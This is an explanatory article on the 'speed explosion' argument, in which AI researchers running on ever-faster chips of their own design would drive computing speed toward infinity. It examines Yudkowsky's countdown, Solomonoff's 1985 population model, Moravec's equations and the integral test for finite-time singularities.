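# The speed explosion: the argument that ever-faster AI researchers would produce runaway computing speed

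## The argument in five premises

The speed explosion is a hypothetical series of ever-quicker doublings in computing speed. It would begin once artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the research that makes computers faster and themselves run on those computers. Each improvement would speed up the AI researchers, so the next improvement would arrive sooner. The idea is one of several arguments about a technological "singularity", which strictly means that some quantity grows without limit before a definite date. The philosopher David Chalmers named the speed explosion in *The Singularity* (2010).

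The best-known statement of the argument is a few lines in *Staring into the Singularity*, an online essay published in 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky's revised version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), keeps the original question: if computing speeds double every two years, what happens when computer-based AIs do the research? Its answer is that the AIs' speed doubles two years after they reach human equivalence, again one year later, and then after six months, three months and a month and a half. *Can Intelligence Explode?*, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), reproduces this countdown in full.

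The table continues the countdown past where the essay stops. Speed here means how many times faster an AI researcher thinks than a human researcher of the same quality.

| Generation | Speed while working | Years for this step | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.125 | 3.875 |
| 10 | 512 | 0.0039 (about 34 hours) | 3.9961 |
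| 20 | 524,288 | 0.0000038 (about 2 minutes) | 3.999996 |

The total never passes four years. The first step takes two years and leaves two, the second takes one year and leaves one, and the third takes six months and leaves six months. Every step takes half of the remaining time, so infinitely many steps fit within the four years, and 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4. Speed doubles at every step, so it passes any finite value before the four years are over.

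### Moore's law and subjective time

The two-year figure comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore projected a doubling every 12 months for the next ten years. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the law's origins. Moore's forecasts were about components, and later writers extended them to computing speed. These writers also use different intervals. Hutter uses 18 months, which would bring the limit forward from four years to three.

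Yudkowsky's essay gets from this trend to the countdown by rewriting one sentence twice. "Computing speed doubles every two years" becomes "every two years *of work*", and then "every two *subjective* years of work". Physical time is time by an ordinary clock, and subjective time is the amount of thinking time that a researcher lives through. The two are the same for humans, but an AI running at speed S lives through S subjective years in one physical year. In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2006) gives the example of a laboratory that leaves a human-level AI running a million times faster than a person from Friday noon to Monday noon. The AI would have more than 8,200 years to think.

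Almost the whole argument depends on restating the law in subjective time, though the change looks harmless. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that the record of past chips fits both versions of the law equally well, because every chip designer so far has lived one subjective year per physical year. He prefers the subjective version because designers improve chips by thinking, experimenting and building, and the orbits of the planets have nothing to do with it. This is reasonable, but it is an assumption about what drives the trend, and the trend itself cannot confirm it.

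If the subjective version is right, then Moore's law, in Hutter's phrase, "predicts its own break-down". By the ordinary clock, it would fail through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect, while the AI researchers themselves would still see one doubling every two years. The tenth generation in the table still puts in two full years of research, but in a day and a half of ordinary time.

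### Speed, population and intelligence

An older and more famous argument concerns better thinking. The statistician I. J. Good made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do better again. Good called this series of ever more intelligent machines an "intelligence explosion."

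A population explosion is rapid growth in the number of AI researchers, each thinking at an unchanged speed. Chalmers coined this term too, for an effect he found in Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, modelled a scientific community that grows as computing gets cheaper, because the same money buys more artificial scientists.

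These ideas are easy to confuse because they all depend on better computers. Hutter defines a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computational resources, without specifying how they are used. Using the extra computing power to run each mind faster gives a speed explosion in the narrower sense used here. If it is used to add more minds, no individual gets faster, as Hutter notes, though a larger society may still produce more inventions per year. *Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates the differences between these options with two comparisons. Ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, because much research has to wait for earlier research. And a chimpanzee, whose brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, cannot do in four years what a human can do in one.

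Chalmers holds that the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion are logically independent, so either could happen without the other. He treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities, so a mind that only runs faster does not count as more intelligent. One can then imagine a series of machines, each more intelligent than its designer but no faster, or a team of researchers of ordinary intelligence who think a thousand times faster than people do.

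The two also reinforce each other. Chalmers supposes that a machine needs two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Infinitely many generations then fit into four physical years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level. The four-year limit comes entirely from the doubling of speed. Without it, each generation would take two physical years, so ten generations would take twenty years and raise intelligence about 2.6-fold. Intelligence would keep growing, but it would not pass every finite level by any fixed date unless the more intelligent machines also finished their work sooner.

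The narrower argument is attractive mainly because the researchers in the table never become more intelligent, so the argument does not need the disputed claim that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this claim the proportionality thesis.

### The premises and how the conclusion follows

Yudkowsky's few lines leave most of their assumptions unstated. Written out, there are five:

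- P1. Computing speed doubles after a fixed amount of research time, T.
- P2. AIs as good as today's researchers do that research.
- P3. Doubling hardware speed doubles how fast each of them thinks.
- P4. Every step of the work speeds up with them.
- P5. The doublings continue long enough to matter.

Suppose the AI researchers of P2 start at human speed. By P1, the first doubling takes them T subjective years of research (two in the standard example), which at human speed is T physical years. By P3, the new hardware makes each of them think twice as fast. By P4, no part of the work lags behind, so the next T subjective years of research take T/2 physical years. By P1, that is enough research for the second doubling. The same reasoning applies at 4 times human speed, 8 times and so on, for as long as P5 allows. The steps last T, T/2, T/4, ... physical years, which add up to 2T.

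*Sustained Strong Recursion* makes explicit several of the assumptions that the 1996 countdown takes for granted. It is a thought experiment about chip engineers who are "uploads", or software copies of human minds, and who run on the chips their own factories produce. For P3, Yudkowsky supposes that the software can turn more parallel chips into faster thinking, since the brain does many things at once. For P4, he supposes that robotics gives the uploads hands and senses that keep pace with their thoughts, and that their customers and investors run on the same chips. For P5, he supposes that the technology has not yet reached its physical limits. He calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and offers it as an illustration of feedback.

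### What changes without each premise

Without P1, the outcome depends on how fast the research gets harder. If each doubling needs 50% more research than the last, the steps take 2 years, 1.5 years, a little over 1.1 years and so on. They still shrink, but their total approaches eight years instead of four. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, the growing difficulty exactly cancels the growing speed, and every step takes two years. This is the ordinary form of Moore's law, except that keeping the trend going now takes ever-faster researchers.

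P2 distinguishes researchers who run on computers from researchers who use them. Chip engineers have used computers for decades, but Yudkowsky doubts that faster computers speed up their work much. He guesses that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had received computers from 2018, a doubling would have taken them perhaps seventeen months instead of eighteen. He had no inside knowledge of Intel, and a reader objected that nobody could design modern chips without modern machines to simulate them. Even so, the uploads would gain far more, because chips from six doublings ahead would make their progress 64 times as fast by the ordinary clock. A mixed team of people and AIs would fall in between, because the human share of the work would hold back the rest.

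If P3 fails, better hardware may still allow more AIs to run at once. The speed explosion then becomes a population explosion, and the case for acceleration depends on how well research can be divided among many workers. The effect can still be powerful. Solomonoff's equations also reach infinity in a finite time, through growth in the size of the scientific community.

If P4 fails, each step has a minimum length. Suppose that six of the original 24 months are spent building a factory, and that faster thinking cannot shorten this work. The first doubling then takes 24 months, the second 15 and the third 10.5, and no later doubling takes less than six. Speed no longer reaches infinity by any date. Ten doublings would still take only about eight years, compared with twenty for human researchers, so a bottleneck of this size would prevent infinite speed but leave much of the acceleration.

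P5 determines how far the process runs. Fast researchers would get through a temporary stall in little calendar time. Yudkowsky imagines chips stagnating for ten years until a hard-won breakthrough. For researchers at speed 64, ten subjective years pass in about eight weeks. A permanent limit would keep speed where it is, however long the researchers think.

### Infinite speed and very high speed

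Taken literally, the argument concludes that computing speed becomes infinite after 2T years. This conclusion needs the strongest form of P5, in which the doublings never end, and hardly anyone defends that form. Chalmers says that physics as currently understood rules out an indefinite series of doublings. *Sustained Strong Recursion* denies that anyone can do infinite computation in a finite time. Solomonoff had already said of his own model that equations usually stop being valid as they approach an infinity.

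Defenders conclude only that a very large speed-up would occur within a few years. Solomonoff remarked that "infinity is a bit high" but thought a growth factor of at least 100 very likely in the 11 years before his equations diverge. His factor measures the size of the scientific community, not the speed of its members. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky 1998) listed the possible endings for a self-improving AI: the process goes on forever, reaches infinity in finite time, or dies out at some level unimaginably far above the human one. Chalmers holds that the arguments give some reason to think that speed might be pushed to its physical limits, and he doubts that the human brain is anywhere near them. Hutter agrees that today's computers are very far from those limits, but warns that engineering difficulties could stop the process well before it reached them.

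Forethought's more recent *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates the probability of finite speedups. It covers improvements in AI software and assumes a limit on how efficient that software can become. It gives a probability of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress, at the recent rate, would fit into one year or less, and about 20% that ten years would fit into one.

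Yudkowsky's own position has changed. His 1996 essay combined computing speeds, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, and found that "the numbers match in: 2021" (quoted in Papworth, 2005, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*). Chalmers cites this as a forecast of the singularity, and adds that Yudkowsky has since marked the essay "obsolete" and endorses neither the date nor the argument from hardware trends. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a general speed-up of technology, and treats faster brains as only one of the things an AI could invest in, alongside larger brains and better designs. None of this refutes the five premises, which contain no calendar date. The countdown starts when P2 becomes true, and a computer with the raw power of a brain does not make P2 true without the software.

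The modest conclusion requires much less of P5 than the literal one. Seven doublings give 128 times human speed, and ten give 1,024 times. On the standard schedule, the seventh arrives about eleven days before the four-year mark and the tenth about a day and a half before it, so a ceiling at either point would barely change the timing. The early doublings matter far more, because the first two take three of the four years. If P1 to P4 held for only three doublings, researchers would be eight times as fast as people after three and a half years. Human researchers would have needed six years to build the same hardware.

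## Solomonoff's 1985 model and how it became the speed explosion

In 1985, eleven years before Yudkowsky's countdown, Solomonoff wrote two equations in which AI researchers increase computing power to infinity by a definite date. Later writers trace the speed explosion to this model, but its researchers only grow in number. The idea that they would think faster came later.

The equations belong to a forecast with seven milestones, lettered A to G. A was already past: the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth, where the modern phase of AI began. B is a general theory of problem solving, C is a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and D is a computer that can read almost any English text and store what it learns. The remaining three lead to the explosion:

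- Milestone E: a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in its own fields, such as mathematics and science.
- Milestone F: a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community.
- Milestone G: a machine with many times that capacity.

Solomonoff considered B the most critical bottleneck. He thought it might take 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. C and D could follow in as little as five or ten years, and E a few years after that. Getting from E to F would then mostly involve copying, because training the first intelligent machine costs a great deal but transferring its memory to a second costs very little. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand people were responsible for advances in computer science, so ten thousand copies would match them. He allowed about ten years for this step, because he expected the price of the machines to keep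 halving about every four years and the first artificial computer scientists to help build the rest.

In Solomonoff's model, progress runs twice as fast once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones. The price of computing then halves every two years instead of every four, so the same money buys still more artificial researchers.

### The two equations

The model has three quantities. The size of the computer science community, people and AIs together, is c. Computing power per dollar is x. Both equal 1 at the start. R stands for yearly spending on AI researchers, and R = 1 means that one year's spending, at the starting price, would buy AIs equal to the entire human community. The equations are:

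dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

In the first equation, the community grows each year by the money spent times what a dollar buys. In the second, computing power per dollar, x, grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that a community of fixed size 1, its original size, would double x every four years, which gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. This adapts P1 to populations of different sizes, so a community twice as large would double x in two years.

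To combine the equations, rewrite the second as dx/dt = A c x and divide it by the first. Time and x both drop out, leaving dx/dc = A c/R. Integrating from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this back into the first equation gives Solomonoff's result:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

At the start c² − 1 is zero, so the community grows only through the spending R. Any positive R lifts c above 1, after which c² − 1 is positive and keeps increasing. Because growth depends on c squared, each doubling eventually takes about half as long as the one before. At ten times the original size, the next doubling takes about seven months and the one after that about three and a half. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's countdown. If growth were proportional to c, the community would double at regular intervals and never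 become infinite. If R is zero, nobody buys any AI researchers, c stays at 1, and computing keeps getting cheaper at the old steady pace.

The date of the infinity is the integral of dc/[A(c² − 1)/2 + R] from c = 1 upwards without limit. Solomonoff gave three values, which come out slightly lower when one works the integral exactly:

| Spending R | Solomonoff's date (years) | Exact integral (years) |
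|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

The differences amount to five to seven weeks and look like the error of a numerical approximation. They do not affect the argument.

The date also depends little on the budget. Cutting the budget by a factor of ten delays the infinity by at most about 13 years, because in that time the original community makes computing ten times cheaper on its own. The smaller budget then buys as much as the larger one would have at the start.

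### The "infinity point" and the hundredfold claim

To attach calendar dates to the model, Solomonoff guessed that in 1985 the hardware for one human-equivalent machine would cost ten million dollars, so ten thousand machines would cost 100 billion. If prices halved every four years, they would fall a thousandfold in about forty years, and ten thousand machines would cost 100 million dollars by about 2025. He took that date as time zero in his equations. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which would put the "infinity point" about 11 years later, around 2036.

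Solomonoff did not expect the model's infinity to occur, and he thought the continuing fall in the price of computing was the assumption most likely to fail. Radically new technologies had kept the price falling so far: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then large-scale integrated circuits. He saw enough new technology coming to continue the trend for several more orders of magnitude. Beyond that, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

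Solomonoff's fallback estimate was at least hundredfold growth in the same 11 years, which would be Milestone G. To convey the scale, he listed a century of developments, including relativity, airplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs and digital computers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year.

Working out the path for R = 0.1 makes it possible to check how modest this fallback is.

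| Size of community (c) | Years from the start | Computing power per dollar (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 14 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 87 |
| 100 | 10.9 | about 8,700 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | about 870,000 |

The model reaches a hundredfold community only about six weeks before the infinity. By then computing has become some 8,700 times cheaper, so its price has halved 13 times in under 11 years, on top of the ten halvings between 1985 and the start. Solomonoff's "at least 100" therefore depends heavily on the assumption he had just singled out as doubtful. A tenfold community is much easier to defend, since it needs between six and seven halvings and arrives after 9.8 years.

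The 11-year figure also depends on the software being ready when the hardware becomes affordable. If Milestone E came twenty years late, while human researchers kept halving the price every four years, ten thousand machines would cost about three million dollars, and the same budget of ten million a year would correspond to R = 3.2. The infinity would follow after about 2.7 years. In this model, late software makes the explosion more abrupt because each dollar buys many more artificial researchers once they exist.

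### A growing population

No quantity in Solomonoff's equations measures how fast an individual researcher thinks. The variable c grows when somebody buys more machines, each equivalent to one human researcher. The variable x is computing power per dollar, which can rise because chips get cheaper, even if they run no faster. Solomonoff did expect faster machines, but the equations don't account for them. He thought their ability to take in many kinds of information at once would become invaluable for predicting the weather or running a space program.

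The model also differs from the countdown in how improvements reach the researchers. In the countdown, every AI moves to the new hardware at each doubling, so the whole research team speeds up at once. In Solomonoff's model, a machine keeps the capacity it had when it was bought, and progress only increases the capacity that the next purchase adds. His explosion therefore depends on a budget for new machines, while Yudkowsky's version doesn't include money.

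The equations can be read as describing faster researchers if c stands for the total amount of research done per year. A community a hundred times as large then has the same c as one of the original size that thinks a hundred times as fast. The two are equivalent only if research divides perfectly among any number of workers, which it does not. Faster researchers avoid this problem, but they need hardware that speeds up each mind, as P3 requires, whereas Solomonoff's machines only need to get cheaper.

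After finishing the paper, Solomonoff added two caveats that partly cancel each other. His estimate of the hardware needed for one human-equivalent machine might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, which would mean a delay of roughly 6 to 13 years at the rate of progress he assumed. He had also probably overestimated the machine size needed to match the whole community, by at least the same factor and probably much more, because simply counting people ignores the advantage of having "two experts in the same head" over having two in the same room.

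Solomonoff reasoned that two scientists working more or less independently produce about twice as much as one, but far more if they communicate very well. People communicate largely in words, which carry little information, and they have very poor access to each other's nonverbal concepts. In a single large machine, every part could consult every other part rapidly and in full detail, so multiplying the machine's capacity by n should multiply its scientific output by much more than n. If so, the equations understate the acceleration. But this afterthought is an argument for larger minds, which need not be fast even if their parts cooperate closely, so it brings the model closer to Good's intelligence explosion than to the speed explosion.

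### From numbers to speed

Yudkowsky also presented his version in November 1996 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that each improvement in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it. Yudkowsky replied, in a message headed *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, that "Recursive Moore's Law", his name for the four-year countdown, would be enough to overcome any such rise in difficulty, even without greater intelligence.

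This clever answer shows what speed adds to Solomonoff's idea. If researchers really do approach infinite speed, they will finish any task that takes a finite amount of thought before the four years are over. But Hanson's worry about difficulty still applies, now to the design of faster chips, and in a reply under the same heading, Hanson (1996) asked for a more detailed argument about the doubling.

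Chalmers joined the two lines of thought in 2010, when he credited Solomonoff's 1985 paper with the argument for a speed explosion and presented Yudkowsky's lines as a succinct version of it. He adds only in a footnote that Solomonoff "also discusses" a population explosion. But judging by the equations, Solomonoff's model seems to describe a growing population, and the speed explosion seems to be a later reading of it.

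Two years later, Hutter called the principle "Solomonoff's law" and considered it the basis of the most compelling argument for a singularity. But his introduction cites Yudkowsky rather than Solomonoff for the speed explosion. The label is less of a problem in Hutter's case because his broader definition of a speed explosion also covers Solomonoff's model.

Writers interested mainly in Solomonoff tend to describe his idea more broadly. Özkural (2013), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, calls the 1985 paper the first on the subject and describes human-level AIs that complement the scientific community and bring a finite but significant gain in practice. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, a biography by his widow, calls the infinity point an early version of the "Singularity" that the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized. Neither description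 mentions researchers who think faster.

Solomonoff can fairly be credited with the feedback loop and the finite date, and Yudkowsky with the use of subjective time. Yudkowsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec also wrote equations for the speed version.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky has dropped the forecast for 2021 in his 1996 essay, which he based on hardware trends. He still accepts a version of the speed explosion argument but doubts that it matters much in practice.

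The forecast is flawed because the hardware an AI needs depends on how well its designers understand intelligence, which a chart of chip speeds doesn't measure. Chalmers made a similar objection in 2010, calling software the biggest bottleneck and hardware extrapolation a poor guide. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he strongly disagreed with the method behind a Kurzweil chart that treated human-level computing power as the threshold for AI. Solomonoff had been more careful, using hardware prices to work out when ten thousand machines would be affordable and allowing up to fifty years for the missing theory.

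Forecasts of the older kind continued. Özkural compared the brain, at roughly 5 teraflops per watt (a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second), with a graphics chip that managed about 6 gigaflops per watt, nearly a thousand times less. Assuming that chips improved by 85% a year, as the manufacturer expected, he concluded that they would match the brain's energy efficiency by 2023, or by 2026 on a slower trend. People could then run brain simulations that were faster than their own brains and used less energy, provided that the simulations were complete and efficient enough. The forecast depends mostly on that condition, and neither trend shows whether it would be met.

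Yudkowsky also lost interest in chips because he expects better algorithms to bring larger gains than extra speed. He remarks that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons. He cites computer chess as an example. Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s machine, had a rating of around 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations per second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of that computing power.

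Better algorithms also bring gains quickly. Yudkowsky compares an investment that grows a hundredfold in one year with another that grows by only 0.1% in one hour. If the gains can be reinvested every hour, the second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year. An AI that rewrites its own code, or rents more computers, might improve on the shorter timescale, while a new generation of chips takes years. He therefore took care to say that his views do not depend on Moore's law continuing.

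Even so, he did not withdraw the argument. If human engineers could improve chips at a steady pace even as the work got harder, he wrote in 2013, then researchers whose own speed rose with the chips should arguably improve them at an explosive rate. He kept the example partly because a faster mind is easier to imagine than a smarter one.

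## The mathematics of researchers who live in computer time

The four-year countdown covers only one pattern of progress, in which every doubling takes the same amount of research. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky replaced it with an equation that works for any pattern. It starts from a research curve R(y), the computing speed reached after y subjective years of research. (This R has nothing to do with the R for spending in Solomonoff's model.)

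For human researchers y is simply the number of years on the calendar, t, and computing speed after t years is R(t). AI researchers get through subjective time at the speed their computers have reached, which is R(y), so:

dy/dt = R(y)

R can be any forecast of how computing would progress under human engineers. Solving the equation then shows how the same progress would unfold in ordinary time if the engineers ran on the chips they designed.

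Yudkowsky explains the feedback by comparing it to saving. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond paying $500 a year will earn slightly more each year, but their total earnings still rise in a straight line. If they keep reinvesting the interest, the rate of growth depends on the total so far, and the total grows exponentially. A program that rewrites itself once to run faster is like the person who buys a single bond, while researchers who move to each new generation of chips are like the person who keeps reinvesting.

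### Solving the equation for Moore's law

Under Moore's law the research curve is exponential. Yudkowsky chooses the unit of time that makes it R(y) = e^y, so the equation becomes dy/dt = e^y. The solution takes three steps:

1. Rearrange to e^(−y) dy = dt. A small amount of research dy takes e^(−y) dy of physical time, which shrinks as research accumulates.
2. Integrate both sides to get −e^(−y) = t − C, where C is a constant.
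3. Solve for y, which gives y = −ln(C − t).

Computing speed is e^y, or 1/(C − t), which grows past every finite value as t approaches C. If the researchers start at human speed, with y = 0 at t = 0, then C = 1. One unit of t is the time human researchers would take to make computers e times (about 2.7 times) as fast.

To get an answer in years, write the same curve as R(y) = 2^(y/T), where T is the research time per doubling. The same steps give:

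t = (T/ln 2)(1 − 2^(−y/T))

As y grows, the last term approaches zero and t approaches T/ln 2. For T = 2 years, the singularity therefore comes after about 2.9 years, compared with four in the countdown.

The countdown and the equation give different totals because they differ on when the researchers receive faster hardware. In the countdown, the researchers work through each generation at the speed they had at its start. In the equation, their speed rises throughout the generation, from 1 to 2 during the first doubling, so they finish it in 1.44 years instead of two. Every later doubling, and therefore the total, also takes about 72% as long as in the countdown.

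Yudkowsky's essay mixes the two versions. After solving the continuous equation, he describes doublings that take 18 months and then nine, which is the stepwise schedule. With an 18-month doubling time, the continuous equation gives doublings that take about 13 months and then six and a half.

Real hardware would probably arrive in batches. For T = 2, the total would be 3.1 years if the researchers upgraded four times per doubling, and 5.3 years if they upgraded only at every second doubling. The exact date is therefore not very meaningful, but the total time is finite in all these cases, provided that the generation time keeps shrinking towards zero.

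### A test for any research curve

The same reasoning works for other curves. At any stage, one more subjective year of research takes 1/R(y) physical years. Adding up these amounts over an unlimited quantity of research gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dy/R(y), from y = 0 to infinity

If the integral is finite, speed becomes infinite at t*. If it grows without limit, speed may become enormous but remains finite at every date. Mathematicians call this Osgood's test, after W. F. Osgood, who published the underlying work in 1898. *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa, 2010) states the test for any positive growth rate and extends it to growth with random disturbances, such as a crack spreading through an aircraft wing.

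A short mathematical note, *Blow up in finite time* (2024), points out that the integral can be used without first solving the equation, and that an upper or lower bound on the integral is also a bound on the date. The bounds are useful here because nobody knows the true research curve. If it always lies on or above a simpler curve that has a singularity, its own singularity comes no later.

The table applies the test to six curves. All of them start at human speed and reach double that speed after two subjective years.

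| Research curve | R(y) | Speed after 4 years, human researchers | Speed after 4 years, AI researchers | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2^(y/2) | 4 | already infinite | 2.9 years |
| Quadratic | (1 + y/4.83)² | 3.3 | 34 | 4.8 years |
| Linear | 1 + y/2 | 3 | 7.4 | none |
| Square root | √(1 + 1.5y) | 2.6 | 4 | none |
| Logarithmic | 1 + log₂(1 + y/2) | 2.6 | 3.5 | none |
| Exponential, then flat at 8 | 2^(y/2), at most 8 | 4 | 8 | none |

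The quadratic curve shows that a singularity does not require Moore's law to continue. On this curve, each doubling of speed would take human researchers longer than the last, but AI researchers would still reach infinite speed in under five years.

The linear curve is the borderline case among simple powers of y. The integral for this curve is 2 ln(1 + y/2), which grows very slowly but has no limit. This is the earlier case in which each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, so speed grows exponentially in physical time, doubling every 1.4 years if upgrades are continuous. On the square-root curve, the AIs' speed rises by the same amount every physical year. If the curve levels off, each subjective year eventually takes a fixed fraction of a physical year, so an infinite amount of research would take forever.

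Hanson objected in the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay that factors can reinforce one another without making growth accelerate. On the square-root curve, for example, faster computers speed up the research and the research speeds up the computers, yet speed rises in a straight line. Yudkowsky agreed that feedback need not lead to explosive growth. He added that with less than linear returns, the version with feedback would be slower than the original, but this is wrong for researchers who start at human speed and never lose speed. They will always have done at least as much research as human researchers would have by the same date, so they can't fall behind.

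### Moravec's equations

Moravec had solved the exponential case nine years earlier, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on superhuman intelligence had made the word "singularity" popular. Moravec used W for the world's knowledge and V for the power of computers, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer power, so that V = e^W. If humans add knowledge at a steady rate, then dW/dt = 1 and the result is Moore's law. If computers do all the work, then dW/dt = V, which is Yudkowsky's equation with W in place of y.

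Moravec considered a mixture of the two most realistic:

dW/dt = 1 + V

The 1 is the steady contribution of humans and V is the growing contribution of computers. Because V = e^W, the equation becomes dV/dt = V(1 + V), and its solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1). Moravec sets the singularity at t = 0, so earlier times are negative. Converted into years, with humans alone doubling computer power every T years, the time left before the singularity is T × log₂(1 + 1/V). For T = 2 this gives:

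| Computers' contribution, compared with humans' | Time left before the singularity |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13.3 years |
| 10% | 6.9 years |
| Equal | 2 years |
| 10 times | 100 days |
| 100 times | 10 days |

For most of this period the trend would look almost normal. Going from 1% to 10% takes 6.4 years, compared with 6.6 if humans worked alone. Even at 10%, computer power is growing only a tenth faster than it would without the computers' help. Steady growth up to that point would therefore be weak evidence against a coming explosion.

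The model adds the contributions of humans and computers together, so slow humans can help but never hold the computers back. This assumption favors a speed explosion, because humans would slow the computers down if some research steps needed a person.

Moravec also thought that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic". It fits inventions that multiply one another's effects, such as a better sorting algorithm, a simpler processor design and a more compact type of circuit. But new knowledge often replaces old knowledge or dilutes its effect, and searching a growing store of knowledge takes computing power too. He therefore tried weaker assumptions, and the singularity remained with V = e^√W and even with the fourth root of W in the exponent. The integral test puts these singularities at times 2 and 24 in Moravec's units, compared with 1 for the original curve.

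If V = W, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. The singularity returns if V = W², which Moravec justified by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. This case therefore relies on more machines as well as faster ones. The boundary between the two outcomes must lie somewhere between W and W², but Moravec found that range "analytically hard to deal with" and left the question open.

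The integral test locates the boundary between growth with and without a singularity, and it doesn't require solving the equations. For V = W log W, the integral of 1/V is log(log W), which grows without limit, so there is no singularity. With one more factor of log W, V = W(log W)² and the integral is −1/log W. This approaches zero as W grows, so the total time is finite and there is a singularity.

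Moravec (2003) used the algebra program Maple to show, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, that raising W to any power above 1 gives a singularity. With an exponent of 1 + 1/n and W = 1 at the start, the singularity occurs at t = n, so an exponent of 1.1 puts it at t = 10 and an exponent of 1.01 at t = 100. He also tried V = W(1 + log W), where the added 1 keeps growth going at the start, and got W = exp(e^t − 1), an exponential of an exponential with no singularity. Squaring the factor in brackets produced a singularity again.

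He could also multiply in further factors, each the logarithm of the one before, and get still faster growth without a singularity. Ord (2026) derives the same boundary in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and argues that growth laws like W log W deserve more attention than they get. Economists usually model this kind of feedback with simple powers, and any simple power that gives faster than exponential growth leads to a singularity.

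There is some reason to expect a factor of log W in practice. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* quotes Kurzweil's suggestion that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so the total value for n users grows as n log n. Ord gives a similar example, in which each AI researcher's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Both examples concern the number of users or researchers rather than their speed, so they support the W log W law better for a population explosion than for a speed explosion.

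### Singularities and fast growth

Knowing whether an equation has a singularity is little help in predicting how fast computers will be in the next few years, because an equation without one can grow much faster at first. Moravec's law with an exponent of 1.01 has a singularity at t = 100, while V = W(1 + log W) has none. Both start with a speed of 1, but by t = 4 the first has reached a speed of about 62 and the second about 10²⁵.

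Nobody can establish from past data alone that a singularity is coming, either. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if a system's capability I grows at a rate of at least a × I^p, it becomes infinite in finite time when p is above 1, but not when p is 1 or less and a stays bounded. The paper proposes that developers could estimate p from their records by checking how steeply the growth rate rises with capability.

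The speed explosion fits this framework. If Moore's law holds in subjective time, speed S grows at the rate (ln 2/T) × S², so p = 2. Jafari and colleagues' formula for the latest possible date then gives T/ln 2 again. On the quadratic research curve p would be 1.5, and on the linear one, 1.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that such measurements cannot settle whether there is a singularity, because the integral depends on the whole curve out to infinity. For example, the research curves in the first and last rows of the earlier table are identical up to a speed of 8, so no measurement below that speed could tell them apart, yet only one has a singularity. This is a serious problem for predicting infinite speed but a much smaller one for predicting a large speed-up, which depends only on a finite stretch of the curve. A measured p well above 1 would be useful evidence for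 predicting a large speed-up.

### Stalls and slowdowns

Yudkowsky's ten-year stall is a flat stretch of R(y) in the equation. At a constant speed S, the stall lasts 10/S physical years, so its length depends on when it comes: ten years at human speed, 15 months at speed 8 and less than four days at speed 1,000.

A singularity could still occur even if progress stalled after every doubling. Suppose that ten subjective years without progress follow each doubling in the original countdown. In calendar time, the stalls last 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, for a total of ten years, so the singularity comes after 14 years instead of four. The stalls would prevent it only if their subjective length grew about as fast as the researchers sped up.

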